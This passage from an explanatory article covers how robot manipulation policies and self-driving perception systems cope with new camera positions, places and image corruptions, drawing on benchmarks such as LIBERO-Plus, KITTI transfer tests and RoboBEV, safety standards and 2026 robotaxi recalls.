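The scores also count partial progress. In the dishes task, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink. A robot that places three dishes but picks up and drops the fourth earns 7 of 8 points, or 87.5%, without finishing the job. The score therefore doesn't measure how often the robot completes the whole task.

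The robot performed significantly worse when the team left out the other data sources and trained it directly on the 104 locations. The same happened when they trained it directly on data from the test homes, so even that data could not replace the broader training. Removing the data from other robots also made performance considerably worse. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the household tasks, but it made the robot much worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, such as a funnel or a pill bottle.

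The team also tested the robots in three real homes, where they performed about as well as in the mock rooms. This is encouraging, but three homes is a small sample. The standard comparisons between versions of the model use 40 attempts in only four locations, so those attempts aren't independent either.

All of the robots' cameras are mounted on the robot, two on the wrists and two between the arms. This helps explain why π0.5 can do well in new homes but much worse in LIBERO-Plus when the external camera moves. Tables and walls vary widely across a hundred homes, but the camera's position on the robot varies much less.

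### Retraining on generated camera positions

In simulation, a developer can generate the missing camera positions. Fei and colleagues replayed the original LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded, which gave them more than 20,000. They varied the camera, background, light, image noise and wording of the instruction, and added unfamiliar objects. They then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on these runs. The table gives its success rates, in percent, and the share of its original failures that disappeared:

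| Change in the test | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 84% |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 50% |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 32% |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 | 30% |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 28% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 11% |

The retraining removed most of the failures caused by camera changes but few of those caused by a new starting pose, which did not vary in the new training data. The target object was also never moved in that data, though moving it is part of the layout test. Replaying a recorded movement works well for changes that affect only the picture, because the movement still leads to the object. If the arm starts somewhere else or the object has moved, the same movement may miss it, and someone has to produce a new demonstration.

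The 92.8% result is good evidence that the policy can learn to cope with many camera positions. It is weaker evidence that the policy can handle kinds of camera change missing from its training, because the same program generated the training and test scenes. The training cameras were at angles 5 degrees away from those in the test, so the test used new views from a familiar range. A harder test would put all the training cameras on one side of the table and the test cameras on the other.

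The tasks were also the same. Since the training runs repeat the original movements, the policy may have learned to repeat them regardless of what the external camera shows. In earlier tests, several policies went to an object's usual place. A policy that does this could pass the camera test without having learned how the camera image relates to the table. Moving both the camera and the target in the same test would show whether the policy has learned this.

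In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 further on images from many camera positions, but for only one of ten long LIBERO tasks. The policy's success from new camera positions fell on the other nine. It had not learned to allow for camera position in general, so the success of the LIBERO-Plus retraining may not extend to tasks outside its training data either.

### Converting the new picture into the old one

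Heo and colleagues propose leaving the policy as it is and changing its input. A separate model converts the pictures from the moved cameras into what the cameras would have shown from their training positions, so the policy receives a familiar view. Converting two pictures takes about 37 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, which is quick enough for a policy that runs ten times a second.

A simple stretch of the picture can't do this job, because objects stand up from the table. Suppose a camera is 1 m above the table and, measured along the table, 1 m from a mug that is 10 cm tall. The rim of the mug lines up with a spot on the table behind it, at a distance of

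1 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.1) = 0.11 m

If the camera moves 60 degrees around the mug, that spot moves by 2 × 11 × sin 30°, or 11 cm. Stretching the image so that every point of the tabletop is in the right place therefore puts the rim in the wrong place. When Heo and colleagues tried this kind of correction on the long LIBERO tasks, success fell to 31.7%, from 49.0% without any correction. Their view-generating model raised success to 88.6%.

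They compared the method with two alternatives, using camera positions absent from training. One was π0.5 trained further on pictures from many positions. The other was GeoAware-VLA, a policy whose vision model extracts three-dimensional features from several views. The success rates are in percent. The last column covers only the long tasks, with the wrist camera moved and the external camera left in place:

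| Policy | External camera, small shift | Medium shift | Large shift | Wrist camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 | 28.6 |
| π0.5, trained on many positions | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 83.1 |
| GeoAware-VLA | 87.1 | 87.2 | 84.0 | 5.2 |
| π0.5 with converted pictures | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 88.6 |

Converting the pictures raised π0.5's average success across the three shifts of the external camera from 69.9% to 94.5%, while further training raised it to 87.2%. But further training made the policy worse than the original π0.5 after a small shift, and success from the original camera position declined as training went on.

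The comparison favours conversion in one respect, because the simulator supplies the exact positions and lens settings of the old and new cameras. On a real robot, someone has to measure them. If someone bumps the camera and nobody notices, the software will use the wrong position and may pass a misleading picture to the policy. A policy trained on many positions doesn't need these measurements. The team also ran trials with hand-held cameras, using printed markers on the table to track each camera's position continuously. This would solve the problem as long as the markers stay in view.

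For the simulated tests, the team also had to train the view-generating model further, on pictures of 491 scenes with the same robot and workspace but different objects and textures. Without this step, success on the long tasks was 33.2%, lower than with no conversion. The team used the original model on a physical robot, where the pictures looked more like its training data. In four tasks with ten attempts each, they replaced one of the two external views with a view from a new position. Conversion kept success close to its level with the original camera, while the policy without conversion did worse on every task.

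Conversion can't recover what the new camera doesn't capture. If a box hides the mug's handle from every camera, the model has to estimate where the handle is, and a plausible estimate could still send the gripper to the wrong side. The method also needs a specific view to convert to, so it is less suitable for a policy whose demonstrations came from many camera positions.

### Telling the policy where the camera is

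Another approach keeps the new picture and gives the policy the camera's measurements along with it. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *G3VLA*, add these measurements to the features that a vision-language-action model computes for each patch of an image. For a pixel at (x, y), they first work out the direction in which the camera was looking:

((x − x₀) / f, (y − y₀) / f)

Here (x₀, y₀) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels, assumed to be the same horizontally and vertically. A cup 100 pixels from the centre lies in the direction 0.2 if f is 500, but 0.4 if f is 250. A policy can distinguish these cases if it receives the direction, but not from pixels alone.

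The directions are relative to each camera, so the method also uses the cameras' positions and orientations to relate patches in different views. During training, the model must predict the three-dimensional position of each visible point, which encourages it to use these camera measurements. The target positions can come from a simulator or from another model's estimates, so the robot doesn't need a depth sensor. At deployment, the robot needs ordinary cameras and their measurements, which the software has to update whenever a camera moves.

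To test new viewpoints, Peng and colleagues re-rendered 500 LIBERO demonstrations from 16 camera positions and then tested the policy from others. They report that G3VLA did better than π0, the policy it builds on, and by a larger margin when the change of view was more difficult. The gains depended on correct camera measurements, which suggests that they didn't come merely from a larger network, though small errors in the measurements did little harm. With the usual cameras, the average success rate on LIBERO rose from 84.6% to between 87.0% and 88.1%, depending on the source of the three-dimensional positions.

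The method was also tested on a physical robot, with ten camera positions in training and three new ones in the test. Each task had four attempts per position, so only 12 from new positions. In the test-tube task, an attempt counted as a success if the robot grasped the tube, even if it failed to place it in the holder. The results for this task therefore measure how well the robot found and grasped the tube more than how well it completed the task.

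Policies that use three-dimensional information can still fail when a camera moves. GeoAware-VLA performed well when the external camera moved, but its success rate fell to 5.2% when the wrist camera moved. Heo and colleagues suggest that it had learned to represent the scene relative to the wrist camera, so moving this camera shifted its whole frame of reference. They did not test this explanation directly.

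### Changing the actions or the training objective

A policy can also describe its movements relative to the camera, and leave it to other software to translate them for the robot. If m is a movement along the camera's axes and R is the camera's orientation relative to the robot, the robot should move by

Rm

In the earlier example of a turned overhead camera, multiplying by the correct R removes the error because it converts "right in the picture" into the correct direction on the table. The robot needs to know only the camera's orientation for this step. The policy still has to recognise the cup and judge its distance, which a change of angle can make harder.

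To avoid measuring the camera at all, a developer can instead build the requirement from Huang and colleagues into training, by penalising any difference between the policy's actions for the same scene s seen from camera positions c₀ and c₁:

‖F(h(s, c₀)) − F(h(s, c₁))‖²

This penalty has to be combined with the usual training objective, the error on the demonstrated actions, because a policy that always gives the same action would satisfy the penalty perfectly but fail at the task. The penalty also requires at least two views of each moment, from cameras that record together or from a simulator. Once trained, the policy runs without camera measurements or an extra model. However, the penalty applies only to the camera positions in the training data, so the policy has to be tested separately from positions far outside that range.

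## How is driving perception tested for places it was not trained in?

Driving software has to work in a new place when an operator opens in another city, and with a new camera position when a manufacturer fits the software to a taller vehicle. The perception system has to find cars, people and lanes and measure where they are, because the car uses those positions to plan its path. Placing a van five metres too far away is a serious error even if the detector recognises it as a van, so researchers score positions and sizes as well as labels.

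### Train in Germany, test in the USA

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared five public datasets after converting them to one format. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, on clear days only. Argoverse was recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh, nuScenes in Boston and Singapore, Lyft in Palo Alto, and Waymo in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco.

Their main detector, PointRCNN, uses lidar instead of camera images. Lidar sensors time reflected laser pulses to record the surroundings as a cloud of 3D points. The detector draws a 3D box around each car, and a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than 0.7 of the volume that the two cover together.

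The scores below are average precision for cars within 70 metres, including partly hidden ones. On KITTI itself, the KITTI detector scored 66.7:

| Test dataset | Trained on KITTI | KITTI with size correction | KITTI plus ten local scenes | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 22.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| nuScenes | 8.8 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 20.5 |
| Lyft | 34.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 65.5 |
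| Waymo | 12.6 | 49.4 | 54.4 | 67.7 |

The last column gives the score of a detector trained on the same dataset it was tested on. The German detector scored lowest on nuScenes, but this does not show that it generalised worst there, because even a detector trained on nuScenes scored only 20.5. That detector scored higher on Lyft, at 25.7. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams and returns far fewer points per car than Waymo's sensors, so part of the difficulty comes from the test data.

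### Why car size mattered so much

The KITTI detector found most of the American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them. Wang and colleagues illustrate the size difference with the best-selling vehicles, a pickup about 5 metres long in the United States and a compact car about 4 metres long in Germany. Lidar usually reaches only the near sides of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data.

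A modest error in size is enough to fail the test. If a box is centred perfectly but 12% too small in length, width and height, its overlap with the true box is

0.88³ = 0.68

and it counts as a miss. Seen from above, where height doesn't matter, the overlap is 0.88², or 0.77, and the same box counts as correct. This may be why the KITTI detector scored 41.5 on Waymo when the team compared the boxes from above, against 12.6 in three dimensions.

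Two checks support the explanation. On the KITTI test set, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI once the team lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes below 0.4. When the team changed each detected box to the car's true size, keeping its position and angle, the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo rose from 12.6 to 59.1. This second check relies on knowing the true sizes, so it identifies a cause but isn't a remedy.

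For a usable remedy, they calculated the difference between the average car in the two places:

Δ = average size in the new place − average size in the training data

One method takes the difference in average car size between the new place and the German dataset, and adds it to the height, width and length of every labelled car in the German scenes. It then scales the lidar points inside each box to fit and trains the detector further on the altered scenes. The method needs no labelled scenes from the new place, only the average size of cars there. Sales figures could supply that average, though in the main experiment it came from the test datasets.

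The correction closed 72% of the gap to the matched detector on Argoverse, 67% on Waymo, 62% on Lyft and 60% on nuScenes. Using ten labelled scenes from the new place worked about as well. A cruder version, which added Δ to the finished boxes, lowered the score on Argoverse from 22.2 to 9.3. The detector had already enlarged its boxes somewhat in response to the longer cars, so adding the full difference made them too large.

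The scores are now out of date, and they come from a sensor that doesn't record colour and is largely unaffected by daylight. A camera system would probably be affected more by how a foreign street looks. But the experiment shows how misleading a guess about the cause can be. Most of the loss came from differences in the length, width and height of the cars, even though the datasets also had noticeably different weather, roads and sensors.

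### The same software on a taller vehicle

Many camera systems convert their pictures into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings as seen from directly above. Barın, Aydemir and Güney (2024), in *Robust Bird's Eye View Segmentation by Adapting DINOv2*, explain how one such method, SimpleBEV, does this. It divides the space around the car into small cells. For a cell at position p, it calculates the pixel at which camera i should see that cell:

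qᵢ = KᵢEᵢp

Eᵢ contains the camera's position and orientation, and Kᵢ describes its lens. SimpleBEV looks up the image features at that pixel, averages them across the cameras, and marks which parts of the map contain vehicles.

An error in Eᵢ shifts everything on the map. Suppose a camera is mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road, and the base of a parked car 30 metres ahead is 2.9 degrees below the horizontal. If a mechanic refits the camera tilted one degree further down and nobody updates Eᵢ, the software calculates the angle as 1.9 degrees and places the car 46 metres away. If the camera is tilted one degree up instead, the software places the car 22 metres away.

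Correct measurements fix this geometry, but other problems remain. A network trained on images taken from the height of a saloon car's roof has had no examples of the top of a bonnet viewed from a lorry's cab. It may also have learned to judge distance partly from how high a car appears in the picture.

In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer (2023) measured the effect of moving the cameras in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the scenes can stay the same. The team rendered 36 datasets, each with a different camera arrangement. One copied the nuScenes arrangement, ten turned the cameras sideways by different amounts, ten tilted them up or down, ten changed their height, and five changed tilt and height together. Each dataset has training and test images, so the team could compare a model trained on the nuScenes arrangement with one trained on the new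 arrangement. Small changes in how the cameras were mounted caused large drops in performance.

The proposed remedy resembles the view conversion for robots, but it happens during training. Software re-renders existing photographs as if the cameras had been mounted elsewhere, and the model trains on these images with the original labels. On average, this recovered 14.7% of the overlap score lost under a new camera arrangement. If a new mounting lowered the score from 0.40 to 0.20, the method would raise it to about 0.23. In the final test, the models were trained on real photographs but evaluated on simulated ones, because no real fleet had enough different mountings. The 14.7% figure may therefore depend partly on how well the models handle simulated images.

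The shortage of varied camera mountings affects the whole field, so a model can lead the nuScenes rankings without anyone having tested it on a second vehicle. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, Pineiro Monteagudo points out that standard datasets are collected in very controlled conditions, while cameras in commercial use are mounted in many positions. The thesis gives the example of data from Verizon Connect, which sells tracking systems for company vehicles.

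### RoboBEV's tests of 33 models

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested what happens when the pictures themselves get worse. Their benchmark, RoboBEV, takes the nuScenes validation images and alters them with software in eight ways: extra brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour, lost cameras and lost frames. Each alteration has three strengths. With 6,019 scenes and six cameras, this gives

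6,019 × 6 × 8 × 3 = 866,736 images

Each altered image is paired with its unaltered original, so comparing a model's results on the two isolates the effect of the alteration. This comparison can't show how the model would do in a new city, because the images still show streets in Boston and Singapore from the same camera positions.

Of the 33 models, 30 use only cameras. The main score, the nuScenes Detection Score, runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. A model's resilience rate is the share of its ordinary score that it keeps.

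Here are five of the camera models. The third column multiplies the ordinary score by the average resilience rate:

| Model | Unaltered | Altered, average | Resilience, average | Darkness | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 0.299 | 71% | 66% | 45% |
| BEVFormer, base | 0.517 | 0.313 | 60% | 49% | 36% |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 0.299 | 55% | 46% | 42% |
| BEVerse, smallest version | 0.467 | 0.227 | 49% | 13% | 14% |
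| SOLOFusion | 0.538 | 0.347 | 65% | 49% | 26% |

Xie and colleagues found that models with better scores on ordinary images usually also scored better on altered ones, but were not generally more resilient. Sparse4D scored 0.12 higher than DETR3D on ordinary images but the same on altered ones. BEVerse also did better than DETR3D in ordinary conditions, but kept only 13% of its score in the dark.

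Many of the weaker models estimate the distance of each pixel as a separate step, and large errors in that step coincided with large drops in performance in snow and darkness. SOLOFusion also estimates distance but combines many earlier frames, which seems to help. The models also differ in image size and pretraining, so the comparison suggests these causes without proving them.

Some of the losses are poor measures of how well a model recognises objects. The hardest version of the lost-camera test removes five of the six cameras, and no model can detect a car behind the vehicle using only a forward-facing camera.

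The three remaining models combine cameras with lidar. One, BEVFusion, scored 0.714 with both sensors and 0.680 with the cameras blacked out. When the team removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree sector ahead, its score fell to 0.334, below the 0.412 of a version trained with cameras alone. The robot policies that lost a wrist camera failed in the same way.

Better pretraining helps against some of the alterations. Barın and colleagues replaced SimpleBEV's image network with DINOv2 and trained only a small set of added parameters. On unaltered images, the larger version scored 43.4, against 42.3 for the original. It kept at least 60% of its score under six of the RoboBEV alterations, whereas the original kept less than 40% under motion blur and less than 30% in darkness. The two were about equal when cameras or frames were lost, as one would expect, since a better network can't recover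 missing images.

### Operational design domains and the standards

An automated vehicle is meant to work only within its operational design domain, a stated set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions. For example, the domain might be city streets in Phoenix, by day or night, except during floods. A developer who knows that the vehicle has a weakness in a certain condition can improve the software or remove that condition from the domain.

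A car can be inside its domain and still meet conditions that differ from its training data. Karlsruhe and Palo Alto would both satisfy "urban roads, dry, daylight", but the KITTI detector did much worse in Palo Alto because the cars there differ in length, which a list of roads and weather doesn't cover. People define the domain in terms they can check, but a network may depend on something nobody thought to list. The car must also detect when it reaches the domain's limits. If the domain excludes dense fog, the car must recognise a fog bank, which is itself a perception task.

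Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization deal with these problems. One of them, ISO 21448 (2022), covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Developers who follow it look for functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in specification or performance, and for the triggering conditions that turn them into dangerous behaviour. For a detector trained on small cars, the insufficiency is a poor estimate of length and the triggering condition is a long pickup.

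ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to test the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk by changing the system or restricting its use. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new hazardous scenarios once the cars are on the road.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, takes a similar approach to components that use machine learning. It covers their safety requirements, the data used to train and test them, the argument that they are safe enough, and monitoring after release. A developer has to explain why the training data suits the intended conditions and what happens where it doesn't. Neither document sets a minimum accuracy, so reaching a benchmark score is not enough to comply.

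### How much can testing rule out?

Suppose a car passes n construction zones without a failure, and each is an independent trial with the same unknown failure probability p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test covers n zones without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After 300 zones without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about ten failures a day for a fleet that passed 1,000 zones a day. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 zones without a failure, or about 474,000 with one failure.

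The bound applies only to the conditions covered by the trials, so trials in three hundred zones in Phoenix give no bound for Boston. Repeated trips past the same cones aren't independent, and vehicles running identical software can fail in the same way. A software update also complicates the bound, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

Testing every combination of conditions separately is out of the question. Ten factors, such as weather, light, road type and camera height, with three levels each give

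3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations

The test would need 17.7 million trials to bound every failure rate at 1%, with 300 trials for each of about 59,000 conditions. RoboBEV tests 24 alterations one at a time, covering eight kinds at three strengths each. Combining the kinds, with each either absent or at one of its three strengths, would give 65,536 conditions.

Developers can do better by choosing combinations carefully. The ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine pairings of levels, which makes 405 in all. Since every scene contains 45 of these pairings, fewer than 20 well-chosen scenes can include each one at least once. Those scenes would expose a system that always fails when fog is combined with a raised camera. They could easily miss a failure that needs three conditions together, or one that happens once in 50 tries.

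### What a benchmark score adds to a safety argument

The risk from perception errors depends on how often each condition c occurs, how often the system errs in it and how often an error leads to harm:

risk = Σ P(c) × P(error | c) × P(harm | error, c)

A benchmark can estimate how often a system errs in the conditions it includes, but usually not how common those conditions are or how often an error causes harm. In an invented example, smoke fills one scene in 1,000. In ordinary scenes, the system errs 1% of the time and one error in 100,000 causes harm. In smoke, it errs half the time and one error in 100 causes harm. The smoke raises the average error rate only from 1% to 1.05%, but it contributes about 50 times as much risk of harm as all the ordinary scenes together.

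The usual scores also ignore how dangerous each error is. The tests by Wang and colleagues counted both a slightly short box around a car 60 metres away and a failure to detect the car directly ahead as misses. A real vehicle also records the same object many times a second, often with several sensors, so one wrong frame may not matter. This repetition does not help if the system is wrong about the object in every frame.

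Poor scores are therefore more informative than good ones. A reproducible failure identifies a triggering condition, however rare, and the developer must then fix the problem, exclude the condition or explain why it is harmless. A good score can support a narrow claim, such as that a new version is no worse in simulated fog or that it tolerates a mounting error of one degree. To draw conclusions about crashes from such claims, developers also need data on how often the conditions occur, tests of the whole vehicle and, as with robots, a check that the simulated results hold on hardware.

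### The recalls of 2026

Robotaxis offer some evidence from the road. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For robotaxis, the resulting "recall" is usually a software update or a restriction on where the cars may go. It covers every car with the software, so the number of recalled vehicles is not the number of failures.

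The clearest perception problem involved smoke. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke on 20 June. Nobody had closed the road with cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under guidance from a remote operator. Zoox reported that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. It found no injuries or similar events, and it updated all 105 affected vehicles on 15 July.

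In Waymo's flood recall, by contrast, the fault lay at least partly in how the system responded to what it detected. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. While working on a final remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the 3,791 affected vehicles away from fast roads at risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change the cars' ability to judge a flood.

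The construction-zone recall in June involved both kinds of fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to the cars wrongly prioritising avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The remedy changed recognition, priorities and speed together, so later results can't show which was at fault.

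Neither area was new to Waymo, which had collected its public dataset in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco years earlier, but closures had changed the roads. It is unclear from the notices whether the training data included similar closures, so we can't be confident that these failures were out-of-distribution.

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department cited three cars that had entered one closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to pass police vehicles slowing the traffic on Interstate 280. It noted that the November incidents came after corrective measures for those in May.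 Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 events, and also suspended freeway service in other states.

Waymo issued two more recalls on 19 November, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, for which Waymo was still preparing a remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer, but something then briefly blocked its view. Keeping track of an instruction once the officer is out of sight is a different skill from recognising the officer, and a test on single images would not measure it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the recalled fleet at 4,488 vehicles.

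None of these reports counts the closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly, so they can't provide a failure rate. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. That rate can fall even if the cars repeatedly fail at roadworks, because closed lanes make up only a small share of the miles.
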